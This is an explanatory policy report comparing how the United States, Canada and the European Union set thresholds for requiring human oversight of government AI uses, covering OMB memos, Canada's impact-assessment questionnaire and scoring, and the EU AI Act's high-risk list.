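# Which government uses of AI require human oversight: how the United States, Canada and the European Union draw the line

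## What a coverage threshold is and why governments use one

A coverage threshold is the test that determines whether a government's use of artificial intelligence (AI) must have human oversight and related safeguards. Human oversight means any required role for a person in an AI-assisted decision, from monitoring the system while it runs to making the final decision. The United States, Canada and the European Union have all written rules requiring human oversight in the public sector, but each sets its own threshold and applies the requirement only to uses that meet it.

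The most important uses involve people's ordinary dealings with the state. British public bodies already use automated decision-making in welfare eligibility checks and fraud detection, according to the ICO, the country's data protection regulator. Between 2015 and 2020 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, also ran a "visa streaming" tool. *When is a decision automated?*, a legal taxonomy of such systems, describes how the tool sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and how the level determined how closely an officer examined the application. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of police comparing the gait of people on station cameras with the stored profile of a known fugitive. In US federal hiring, AI can screen résumés against a job's minimum qualifications.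 Kupor (2026), director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, assessed this use among others in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*.

The same governments also run spam filters, chatbots that point people to the right web page, and software that forwards emails containing a certain keyword. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists all of these as activities outside the Canadian rule, and a human reviewer would probably add little to any of them.

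Review takes staff time. A US agency with a covered use has to test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, find a reviewer who did not help build the system, train the operators and, where appropriate, offer affected people an appeal. Vought (2025) set these duties in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, and reminded agencies to keep safeguards in proportion to the risk of the intended use. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly favors formal, fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and suggests that something lighter may be enough elsewhere. Even listing every system takes work. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial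 Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it "impracticable" to make agencies report each use of AI inside off-the-shelf commercial products, although they must still report every high-impact use individually.

### The parts of a threshold

Any coverage threshold has three parts: a definition of the systems it covers, a test of how serious the use is, and a rule on who applies the test. Any of the three can exclude a system.

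The definition of a covered system can exclude software before anyone considers how it affects people. For example, a benefits office might use software that refuses applications by following rules that officials wrote by hand. Under Vought's memo this software is not AI, because the American definition excludes systems whose behaviour depends only on human-written rules. The Canadian rule could cover the same software, since it applies to any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, whether or not it is AI. However, it does not cover software that merely applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. Definitions can also exclude whole institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency, the national tax authority, is exempt because of the statute that created it, whatever its systems do.

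Whether an AI use is serious enough to be covered can depend on its purpose, even when the equipment is the same. At an automated border gate, an AI system may check a traveller's face against the photograph in the passport's chip. The European Commission regards this as verification, which the EU's list of high-risk biometric uses excludes. If the gate also searches for the face in a criminal database, the system is carrying out remote biometric identification, which is on the list.

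An interested party usually applies the test. A Canadian department scores its own system with a questionnaire, and the instructions in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* tell officials to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer. A department that knows little about a system it bought can therefore get a lower score than one that has studied the same system and found its risks. The score matters because, under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems at the two lower impact levels may make decisions without direct human involvement.

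All three jurisdictions start with self-assessment, in which the body that builds or uses the system classifies it. In the United States, the agency classifies its own uses. In the EU, the provider, usually the developer and possibly a private company, classifies the system. Other officials can intervene afterwards, but only if they review the classification. Each US agency has a Chief AI Officer, who may overrule a finding that a use is not high-impact. In the EU, national authorities can order a provider to correct a wrong classification and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

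One part can also offset another. Canada's definition is broad, but that makes little difference for a system that then scores low on the questionnaire. Similarly, a strict list of serious uses has little effect if the people who apply it read it generously. Comparing definitions alone can therefore mislead, because the country with the widest definition may not put the most systems under human oversight.

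### Three designs

The United States lists categories of use that an agency must treat as high-impact unless an official documents that the use does not meet the underlying definition. Canada uses a scored questionnaire to place each system at one of four impact levels, and the duties grow with the level. The EU lists high-risk uses in Annex III of the AI Act, its general law on AI. A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk class if the system meets one of four conditions and does not profile people.

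Each design has a weakness. A closed list gives agencies and suppliers a fairly predictable answer, but it excludes harmful uses that nobody foresaw until someone amends it. The European Commission can amend the EU's list, within limits. The American list is open-ended, so agencies must also consider uses that are not on it, which leaves more to their judgment. A questionnaire can capture differences of degree that a list misses, such as how long the effects of a decision last or whether officials can reverse it. But the outcome depends on how its designers weighted the questions and how the respondent answered them.

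The three texts also differ in legal force. The American memo and the Canadian directive are instructions from the centre of government to its own departments. The AI Act is legislation that binds private suppliers as well as the public bodies that use their systems.

Canada acted first. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) took effect on 1 April 2019, with compliance due a year later. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to move the starting date of its duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In the United States, Young's (2024) memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave federal agencies a threshold in March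 2024, with separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. Vought replaced that memo in April 2025 and merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI.

### Covering too little and covering too much

If a threshold covers too little, a consequential system can run without the safeguards and harm the people subject to its decisions. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) gives the example of WISeR, a planned test of AI in Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. The AI would help with prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. If the AI wrongly flags a treatment as suspicious, a patient may wait for necessary care or go without it.

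Errors of this kind are also hard to discover, because an agency owes the public less information about a system below the threshold. The British Home Office, for example, had used its visa tool for about five years before it came into public view in 2020, when the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the law firm Foxglove challenged it as discriminatory and opaque.

Covering too many uses slows projects down and keeps some useful ones from starting. Kupor argued that agencies may already be harming the efficiency and quality of federal hiring by failing to adopt AI, at a time when the government wants to cut the average time to hire to 80 days. The Government of Canada excludes pure research from its directive to avoid burdening researchers or discouraging experiments. For some uses, a compulsory human step would even do harm. Vought's memo gives the example of a safety mechanism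 that has to act immediately to prevent an injury. It would be useless if it had to wait for a person's approval.

Over-coverage can also weaken oversight of serious uses. Time spent reviewing trivial systems leaves less for the systems that matter, and some agencies have few reviewers. Langevin observed that small bodies such as the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which works in criminal justice, may struggle to set up even the basic processes that the current US memo requires. A very wide threshold could lead such an agency to produce cursory paperwork for every system, including any that affects a person's liberty.

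Over-coverage takes extra hours and causes delay for the agency itself, while the harm from under-coverage falls on an applicant or patient who may not know that a model had any part in the decision. An agency that also makes the first classification therefore has an incentive to choose the lower one, and a private provider in the EU has a similar incentive to prefer an exception. Officials and companies may not act on these incentives, but the incentives are a reason to want evidence from someone who did not make the classification.

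### Human involvement as a duty and as a reason for exemption

The hardest problem in drawing the line is that classifying a system triggers a duty of human involvement, but an agency or provider can also cite human involvement as the reason for not classifying it. An example of the duty is *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use.

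Suppose an agency uses AI to summarise résumés and match them to a job's requirements, and an official then decides who goes forward. The decision matters to the applicants, but the agency can argue that the official made it and the AI only helped. If that argument is accepted, the use falls below the coverage threshold, and the AI-specific duties to test the tool, monitor its results and train the official who relies on it do not apply. The exemption depends on the official working carefully, but it removes some of the safeguards that would have kept that work careful.

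European lawyers knew this difficulty from data protection law well before the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation has special rules for decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so those rules do not apply when a human plays a meaningful part in the decision. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) repeats a warning from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, that an organisation cannot escape the rules "by fabricating human involvement".

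The authorities behind the newer thresholds have responded to this problem in different ways. Canada's directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision and the system only supplies a score or a summary. The European Commission starts from the system's purpose, which a person's presence does not change. Human involvement therefore has no effect on whether the system is on the Annex III list, though it can help a provider show that the system does only preparatory or narrowly procedural work. Vought's memo allows a high-impact finding with or without human oversight, but its definition covers only AI whose output is a "principal basis" for the decision, so the official's role can still affect whether a use is covered. Kupor's personnel office interprets the phrase to mean that AI output is generally not a principal basis when an official independently reviews the underlying record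 and decides on that. Where officials merely ratify what the AI produced, the agency must treat the use as high-impact, even if it has a formal review step.

This distinction is sensible in principle, but the two situations look alike from outside because a person signs the decision in both. Telling them apart requires evidence of what reviewers do, such as how long they spend on a file, whether they open the source documents, and how often they disagree with the system. Kupor asks agencies to check the accuracy of résumé screening by sampling, as a condition of treating it as not high-impact. The general American rule requires no such check for uses that are not high-impact.

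A threshold needs some measure of how far a decision rests on the AI, because a simpler rule that ignored human involvement would treat very different tools alike. The European Commission describes a tool that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines without analysing the case. This tool leaves more of the decision to the official than one that recommends refusal, and a rule that ignored the difference would impose the full set of duties on something close to a search engine. The measurement usually comes from the agency or company that would have to carry out those duties.

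## The US rule: presumed high-impact categories that agencies can rebut

In the United States, each agency makes that assessment itself under OMB memo M-25-21. OMB's director, Russell Vought, sent the memo to every executive department and agency, including the independent regulators, on 3 April 2025. OMB appears not to have amended it since. A later memo on language models, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), tells agencies to check free open-source models against M-25-21 before using them. The high-impact category was still in use in August 2026. That month, the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

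### The definition and its six interests

AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision or action has a significant, material, binding or legal effect on at least one of six interests:

- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
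- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified

A use has to meet both parts of the definition. A model that drafts a press release may write nearly all of the text without affecting anyone's rights. A model that comments on an asylum claim falls outside the definition if its output is only a minor input to the officer's decision.

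Vought did not define "principal basis" or "significant". The wording suggests that a decision can have more than one principal basis, so a risk score and an interview could both count. Elsewhere the memo gives a shorter definition, which refers readers to the full one. The shorter definition mentions only effects on "rights or safety", so on its own it would leave out a model that controls valuable government property. The full definition includes such property.

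### The 15 presumed categories

The memo also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Six concern physical safety: critical infrastructure and emergency services, robots and vehicles that could seriously injure someone, the use of force, hazardous chemicals and biological agents, the design of equipment whose failure would be dangerous, and access to government buildings. Another covers healthcare, including the allocation of care under public insurance, where Medicare plans to test AI in prior authorisation. One category covers sanctions and trade controls, and another covers blocking or hiding protected speech.

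The other six categories cover most government decisions about individuals. The law enforcement category includes "production of risk assessments about individuals", "identification of criminal suspects" and "forecast of crime", together with face matching, social media monitoring and decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. The immigration category includes "risk assessments related to foreign nationals seeking temporary or permanent access" to the country. The benefits category includes "determination of continued eligibility for ongoing benefits" and "detection of fraudulent use or attempted use of government services". The federal employment category covers "pre-employment screening", pay, promotion and "recommending disciplinary action". The last two categories are biometric searches for one person among many in public places, and translation where the answers are legally binding or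 directly inform an agency's decision.

Several of these entries, such as risk assessments and disciplinary recommendations, describe advice that normally goes to an official, who then decides. The list therefore seems to cover systems that assist a decision-maker as well as those that replace one.

Agencies must also consider whether unlisted uses are high-impact, but the memo requires a written explanation only when an agency decides that a listed use is not high-impact. If an agency decides that an unlisted use is not high-impact, it need only record that decision in the yearly inventory.

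### How an agency rebuts the presumption

To rebut the presumption, "an appropriate agency official" determines that the use does not meet the definition of high-impact and sends written documentation to the Chief AI Officer (CAIO). The memo does not prescribe a form for the documentation. Officials should consider the AI's specific output and its potential risks, but they do not have to carry out a formal risk assessment.

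The CAIO receives the document only as notice, so the use leaves the high-impact class without the CAIO's approval. The CAIO must keep a central record of determinations and may reverse any of them at any time, but has no express duty to review them and no deadline for doing so. The CAIO is also responsible for promoting AI adoption in the agency, which may make reversals less likely.

The body of the memo requires agencies to report determinations to OMB "upon request", but the table of deadlines at the end requires them to report directly to OMB every year and within 30 days of a significant modification. The table only summarises the body, so "upon request" is probably the operative rule, though an agency could reasonably be unsure.

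Each agency must publish a summary of every determination and its justification, as far as the law allows, or state that it has none. The memo gave agencies 365 days to do this and promised detailed instructions. OMB's instructions for the 2025 inventory explain how to report and publish waivers, but have no matching section on determinations. The previous year's instructions, *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), required CAIOs to recertify every active determination by 1 December 2024, submit a form to OMB for each, and post the list online. Agencies must still publish the summaries, but without a common format it is harder for outsiders to notice when one is missing or uninformative.

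### The condition inside the list

A further problem with the list's wording is that the presumption applies to "AI that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action" in one of the 15 categories, and the definition of high-impact AI already contains the same principal-basis condition.

A presumption normally lets people infer a disputed fact from one that is easier to establish. For example, the law may presume that someone who has been missing for many years is dead. Under the US rule, the disputed fact is usually how far the decision rests on the AI, but on a literal reading the agency must accept that fact before the presumption applies. The only thing left to presume is that the decision has a significant effect, which few people would dispute for an asylum claim or a dismissal.

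Suppose a model scores benefit claims for likely fraud, and an investigator reads each flagged file before stopping a payment. An official may believe that the payment stops because of the investigator's review and that the score is not a principal basis for the decision. On the literal reading, the use was then never on the list, so the official does not have to submit a document to the CAIO and the agency does not have to publish a summary. Written determinations would be necessary only in the unusual case where AI is a principal basis for a decision in a listed category but the decision has little effect.

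The body of the memo supports a stricter reading. It calls for written documentation when a use in one of the categories "does not actually meet the definition of high-impact", and according to a footnote, AI can operate within a high-impact category without being a principal basis for the decision. Both passages make sense if a use's subject alone puts it on the list. The fraud model would then be presumed high-impact, and the official would have to explain in writing why it was not high-impact.

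The stricter reading is better because it gives the determination procedure a purpose. But it conflicts with the list's opening words, which an agency can cite in favor of the literal reading. An affected person can do little to force a resolution, because the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public". OMB could settle the question with a short clarification.

### What changed from the 2024 memo

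The previous memo did not have this problem, because Young presumed coverage whenever an agency used AI, or expected to use it, "to control or significantly influence the outcomes" of a listed activity. The phrase "principal basis" appeared only in the definitions and in the instructions for applying them. The fraud model influences which payments stop, so it would have been on the list even if the investigator had the final say, and only the CAIO could have taken it off.

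| | Young's memo (2024) | Vought's memo (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI that triggers the presumption | Controls or significantly influences the outcome | Serves as a principal basis for the decision or action |
| Who may rebut it | The CAIO, who may not delegate the task | An appropriate official, who notifies the CAIO |
| What the rebuttal needs | A documented risk assessment of the system in its context | Written documentation |
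| Report to OMB | Within 30 days, with supporting evidence | Upon request, according to the body of the memo |
| Renewal | Yearly certification | No yearly certification |
| Publication | A summary of each determination | A summary of each determination |

The final test changed much less than the procedure. Under both memos, what matters is whether the output is a principal basis for a consequential decision, so a tool that properly falls outside the 2025 rule might well have fallen outside the 2024 rule too. The new definition is wider in one respect, because the 2024 definition of rights-impacting AI covered only decisions about "a specific individual or entity" and the 2025 definition has no such limit. A forecast used to send more police to a neighbourhood fits the new wording more easily.

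The change removed a check on systems that influence decisions but that agencies do not consider decisive. Under the 2024 memo, a senior official had to assess such a system, give reasons for excluding it and send the evidence to OMB. Under the 2025 memo, a more junior official can write the explanation, and if the list is read literally, nobody has to write one.

The list of categories also became shorter. Young's memo had two partly overlapping lists of 14 categories each. They included tools that detect emotion or deception, student monitoring, tenant screening, home valuation, the choice of whom to audit, and recommendations on child custody. The 2025 list names none of these, so agencies no longer start by presuming that such uses are covered. They must still consider whether each use meets the definition, which still mentions education, housing and credit. The new definition drops references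 to the environment and voting infrastructure.

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the broader aim is for accountability for AI to follow the existing process for government information technology "instead of creating new layers of approvals". Extra approvals are a real concern in a large department, where requiring one official to approve every determination personally could delay many harmless projects. However, the 2025 memo still requires the CAIO to approve every waiver personally, so its drafters did not consider such approval unworkable in general.

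### OMB's reply to comments on the 2024 definition

The 2024 wording was narrower than an earlier draft. The draft definition, as quoted by Adi in comments for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, covered AI whose output "serves as a basis" for a decision with significant effects, while the final memo required the output to be a "principal" basis. Adi called the rights-impacting category very broad and argued that the extra requirements would discourage the government from adopting useful technology.

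OMB received 208 written submissions on the draft between 2 November and 5 December 2023. Its published reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), acknowledges complaints that the definitions could cover innocuous uses. In response, OMB adjusted some of the language and added and removed listed uses. It did not explain why it added "principal", so it is unclear how much the industry's objection contributed.

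Other commenters asked OMB to add more uses to the lists, including any use of AI in healthcare. OMB decided what to add by considering whether a federal agency was likely to undertake the activity, whether the use was concrete enough for safeguards to work, and whether the lists already covered it. It moved the lists to an appendix so that it could update them more easily.

OMB also rejected two other designs. Some commenters wanted an exhaustive list of consequential decisions. OMB answered that the technology changes quickly, that agencies' missions vary too much for any list to be complete, and that risk depends heavily on context. Others proposed several tiers of risk like those in the EU's AI Act, but OMB considered it more streamlined to have a single threshold and a list of uses presumed to meet it.

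Agencies know how their officials use a tool, which is a good reason to let them depart from a central list. It is also a reason to make them record what they found. The 2024 memo did this by requiring a risk assessment of the specific system in its setting. The 2025 memo kept the agencies' discretion but dropped that requirement.

### Other ways out of the safeguards

The high-impact test applies only to software that meets the memo's definition of AI. That definition excludes software that follows only human-written rules and systems that learn solely by repeating an observed practice exactly. Technical simplicity does not exempt a system. A small statistical model that learned from past cases to predict which claims are fraudulent counts as AI, even though a complicated set of hand-written rules that could stop the same payment does not.

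The memo also excludes AI that is a component of a national security system, a legal category that broadly covers systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. The November 2023 draft of the earlier memo had the same exclusion, and commenters feared that agencies would cite a minor security purpose to exempt tools for policing or immigration. OMB replied that the president's executive order on AI required the exclusion and that federal law limits which systems qualify. National security systems follow separate policies. A presidential memo of June 2026 directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

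The intelligence agencies do not have to apply the high-impact safeguards to any of their AI, although the memo encourages them to do so. The Defense Department must apply the safeguards to high-impact AI outside national security systems, but it does not have to list its uses in a public inventory. Young had required the department to publish at least the number of its uses that affected rights or safety, but Vought's memo has no equivalent requirement.

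Using a common commercial product is a less certain way to avoid the high-impact requirements. The memo's definition of an "AI system" excludes products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map software. But the high-impact test applies to "AI", a separately defined term without that exception, and OMB's inventory instructions require agencies to report any high-impact use individually. For example, an agency can normally report summarising long documents as one common use across all its offices. But if officials relied on those summaries to decide benefit claims, the use could be high-impact whatever product produced them.

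Uses that would otherwise need the safeguards can be excused in two other ways, the first of which is an exemption for pilots. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the CAIO certifies and centrally tracks it, people can opt in or out with notice "when possible", and the agency applies the safeguards "where practicable". The memo sets no specific limit on how many people a pilot may affect or how long it may last. The exemption was new in 2025, as Langevin noted. The 2024 memo had encouraged pilots as a final stage of testing, but only with strong monitoring and safeguards.

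The second is the waiver, which lets the CAIO leave out one or more safeguards for a particular application if applying them would do more harm than good to people's safety or rights, or if they would be "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's essential work. The 2024 memo states these grounds in the same words, although Langevin described the newer standard as more permissive. The second ground is broad, and under both memos the agency itself judges whether an impediment is unacceptable.

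A waiver takes more work than a determination that a use is not high-impact. The CAIO must base the waiver on a written risk assessment, report it to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. The use remains high-impact, and every safeguard the CAIO has not waived still applies. A determination removes all of the safeguards, and any appropriate official can make one. An agency that finds a safeguard inconvenient therefore has a reason to argue that the use is not high-impact.

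Langevin found that the Labor Department and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency did not expect to issue any waivers. This may be because they intend to comply in full or because they expect few of their uses to count as high-impact.

### What the threshold requires

Besides testing, impact assessment and training, agencies must monitor high-impact systems after deployment and, where appropriate, let users and the public give feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the safeguards for their high-impact uses. If a use does not comply and has no waiver, the agency must safely stop using the AI function.

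The memo's central provision on oversight requires agencies to ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". It does not specify who should intervene, when, or with what information. An agency could have an official approve each decision, a supervisor check a sample, or a technician watch for malfunctions, and argue that its choice was suitable.

Agencies must also provide a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only when this is practicable and consistent with their existing practices. The 2024 memo was firmer and required agencies to identify the decisions that AI could not make without additional human oversight, and to provide a fail-safe whenever immediate human intervention was not practicable.

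People affected by AI-enabled decisions must have access to "timely human review" and a chance to appeal negative effects, "when appropriate". An agency may use its existing appeals process for this. A benefits office could let an AI system refuse a claim and have a person hear any appeal, unless another law required an official to make the original decision.

An appeal helps only people who know they have something to contest. Young's memo required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, and to let them choose a human alternative where practicable, with exceptions for fraud detection and criminal investigations. The 2025 safeguards include neither requirement, although other laws may still require notice of a refusal.

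The memo therefore does not impose a general requirement that a human authorise each decision. It does require a named official to sign the impact assessment and accept the risk of using the system, but that official may never see an individual case.

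## The Canadian rule: a questionnaire that assigns one of four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is more specific than the American memo about when a person must make the decision, and it bases that requirement on a questionnaire score. Before a federal department uses a system to make or support an administrative decision, such as granting a permit or refusing a benefit, it fills in the questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). The score determines the system's impact level, from level I (little or no impact) to level IV (very high impact).

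At every level, the department must consult its lawyers, test the system, monitor its results and offer people a way to challenge decisions. Other requirements, including the amount of human involvement, increase with the level. The directive therefore doesn't require a human to make the decision if the system falls outside its scope or scores low enough.

### How the questionnaire produces a score

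The Government of Canada's current instructions, dated May 2026, set out 65 questions about risk, together worth up to 169 points. The sum of the points is the raw impact score.

| Risk area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, the groups the programme serves, legal authority | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | What it can do, who built it, who answers for it | 9 | 17 | 10% |
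| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning, how it uses protected characteristics | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | The kind of decision and the line of business | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, finances and the environment, how long they last and whether officials can reverse them | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, bias and accuracy | 16 | 55 | 33% |

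Level I covers scores up to 25% of the maximum, level II covers 26% to 50%, level III covers 51% to 75%, and level IV covers 76% and above. The bands use whole percentages, and the instructions give no rule for a score such as 50.5%.

The data questions can add slightly more points than the questions about effects on people. Because the points are added together, a severe effect alone cannot put a system at a high level. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision would have 60 points, or 36%, which is level II. It would need another 27 points from the other areas to reach level III. Most systems that make serious decisions about people probably get some of those points, since they use personal information. But a simple, well-documented system that relies on little data could stay at level II even if its decisions did lasting harm. A system with the maximum score for system,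 algorithm and data would reach level III even if it had no points for its effects on people.

### The reduction for mitigation

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 mitigation points, cover how the department manages the risks. Consultation accounts for 10 points. The other 67 are for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, such as audit trails and a process for challenging decisions. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 or more), the tool takes 15% off the raw score; otherwise the raw score stands.

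Suppose a system that assesses disability benefit claims has a raw score of 95. That is 56% of 169, which puts the system at level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls by 14.25 points to 80.75, which is 48%, or level II. With 61 mitigation points, the score would stay at 95 and the system at level III.

The reduction can have this effect on any raw score from 51% to just under 60% (87 to 101 points), because 85% of 60% is 51%, where level III begins. It can also move a system from level IV to level III if the raw score is between 76% and about 89%, and from level II to level I if the raw score is between 26% and about 30%.

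A department can get the reduction without consulting anyone, because the other mitigation questions are worth more than 62 points. There is no partial credit, so a department gains nothing by raising its mitigation score from 20 points to 50, but one with 61 has a strong reason to find one more.

The instructions call the score after any reduction the "current score", but they tie the level to the "project's score percentage" without specifying which score that is. The current score is the more plausible reading, because otherwise the reduction would not affect the department's duties. The Government of Canada's notes on the tool's code also describe an assessment that combines the raw and mitigation scores. The results panel of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* shows the level with the current, raw and mitigation scores, so anyone who has these results can work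 out whether the reduction lowered a system's level.

Under the instructions, implementing the measures that the directive requires at each level "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project", which appears to contradict this reading. The two rules are compatible if they apply at different times. A department with a level III system cannot drop to level II merely by doing what level III requires, but it can complete a new assessment with updated information. It must complete at least two anyway, one at the start of the design phase and one before launch, and measures introduced in between could earn mitigation points the second time. Some of those measures, such as a way to challenge decisions, are compulsory, so a department can earn part of its reduction by following the rules.

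### What the boundary between levels II and III is worth

Appendix C of the directive sets out the duties at each level. In the 2023 version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which writes and oversees administrative rules for federal departments, the main differences between levels were as follows.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical effects of a decision | Reversible and brief | Likely reversible and short-term | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Irreversible and perpetual |
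| Human role in each decision | None required | None required | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Peer reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

For levels I and II, the row on human involvement allowed decisions "without direct human involvement." For levels III and IV, the department had to build specific points for human intervention into the process, and a human had to make the final decision.

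The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft for consultation, kept this dividing line but gave people a larger role at every level. At the lower levels, the system could still decide without direct human involvement, but people would take part in quality assurance and could override its decisions. At the higher levels, people would also review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. The Secretariat revised the directive in 2025 but did not follow the draft in every respect. Under the May 2026 instructions, human involvement still increases with the impact level.

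One mitigation point could therefore determine whether an official has to decide each disability benefit claim. Under the 2023 rules, at level III an official would make every final decision, and the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, would have to approve the system before it operated. At level II, the software could refuse a claim without anyone looking at it first, though the claimant would still receive an explanation and could challenge the refusal.

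There is a reasonable case for the reduction because it gives departments an incentive to check their data and keep audit trails. A system with those safeguards probably makes fewer mistakes, and its mistakes are probably easier to correct. But the safeguards do not change what a wrong refusal does to someone who depends on the benefit. The directive associates level III with effects that are ongoing and hard to reverse, and a privacy assessment does not shorten them. Applying the reduction only to the points for system, algorithm and data would keep most of the incentive without lowering the points for the seriousness of the decision.

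Levels II and III both require peer review by at least one expert, so the most important consequence of dropping from level III to level II is that a human no longer has to make the decision.

### Who answers the questions and who checks the answers

The Government of Canada recommends that a team with expertise in the programme, the technology and the data carry out the department's self-assessment. It also tells officials to have documents ready in case someone asks for evidence.

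The instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when an answer is unknown can affect the result as much as the mitigation reduction. Suppose the supplier of the benefit system does not tell the department how it collected its data, and the missing answers would have added 12 points. The raw score falls from 95 to 83, or 49%, which puts the system at level II before the department receives any mitigation points. The same instruction is cautious for the mitigation questions, because an unknown answer makes the reduction harder to get.

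Officials cannot know everything about a system at the start of the design phase, so scoring every unknown answer as high risk would give many early projects too high an impact level. That argument is weaker for the second assessment, which is supposed to describe the system the department built. Giving unknown risk answers the highest score at that stage would encourage departments to get the information from their suppliers.

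Peer review is the main check on the department's answers. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer first compares the answers with the available evidence to confirm the impact level. If the reviewer finds discrepancies that call for a new assessment, the review should pause until the department has dealt with them. The final report should include a statement validating the level. The American memo provides no comparable outside check when an agency decides that a use is not high-impact.

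However, the department chooses the reviewer and may pay for the review. The guide requires reviewers to disclose payment and professional ties as possible conflicts of interest. It recommends experts from outside the department and warns that two departments reviewing each other's systems could appear biased. Reviewers work largely from documents the department supplies and need not reproduce the system's outputs. They cannot set the impact level, and the department can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. The senior official responsible for the programme considers the report before launch.

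Peer review also starts only at level II, so a department that wrongly scores a system at level I doesn't need a reviewer, who might have found the error. A level III system wrongly scored at level II is more likely to be challenged, because a reviewer has to check the score.

Publication offers some protection at every level. The department must post its assessment results on the government's open data website, in English and French, before using the system. At level II and above, it must also publish the peer review, or a plain-language summary if security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure. An applicants' group or a journalist could then compare the department's answers with what they know of the programme. They would find it harder to dispute answers about the training data or the model, because few people outside the department and its supplier can inspect them.

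The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat maintains the questionnaire, helps departments interpret it and oversees compliance. The instructions do not require departments to get the Secretariat's approval for a score. Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that the Secretariat serves, had to approve level IV systems, but this applied only when a department's own answers produced a level IV score.

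In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who worked on the Secretariat's data and AI policy team, described the sanctions available to the Secretariat. These ranged from extra training to financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority. They reported that the Secretariat had not yet taken disciplinary action under the directive. Departments had published only five assessments by then, so there was little to enforce, though the low number may partly reflect non-compliance. Bitar and colleagues attributed it to the exclusion of older systems and the demands of the pandemic, and thought many institutions might not have known about the directive.

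### What the directive leaves out

The questionnaire applies only to systems within the directive's scope. According to the Government of Canada's guide to that scope, the directive covers about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency and Invest in Canada Hub are exempt under the laws that created them. The directive covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces.

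Systems that a department developed or bought before April 2020 are exempt until the department significantly modifies them. Better analytical capabilities, a new group of clients or use in a different service would bring an old system under the directive. Routine maintenance, security patches, a move to cloud hosting and retraining a model would not, unless the retraining significantly changed how the model works. A department could therefore keep using an old model for years, with new data, without completing an assessment. The exemption spared departments from reassessing every existing system at once, but old systems can do as much harm as new ones, and the exemption has no end date.

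The directive's exemption for research ends when a system's results affect real clients. The directive therefore applies to even a small pilot if its outputs contribute to decisions about them. This makes it stricter than the American memo, which has an exemption for pilots.

The directive excludes software that applies clear legal criteria and systems that only carry out calculations. Sorting applications by age and province of residence is exempt if legislation sets the criteria and applying them takes no judgment. The directive does cover sorting the same applications by complexity, using criteria that a machine has worked out. The exclusion is sensible where the law leaves nothing to decide, but the department has to judge whether a legal criterion is that clear. For example, an official may need to weigh the facts to decide whether an applicant is "ordinarily resident" in Canada.

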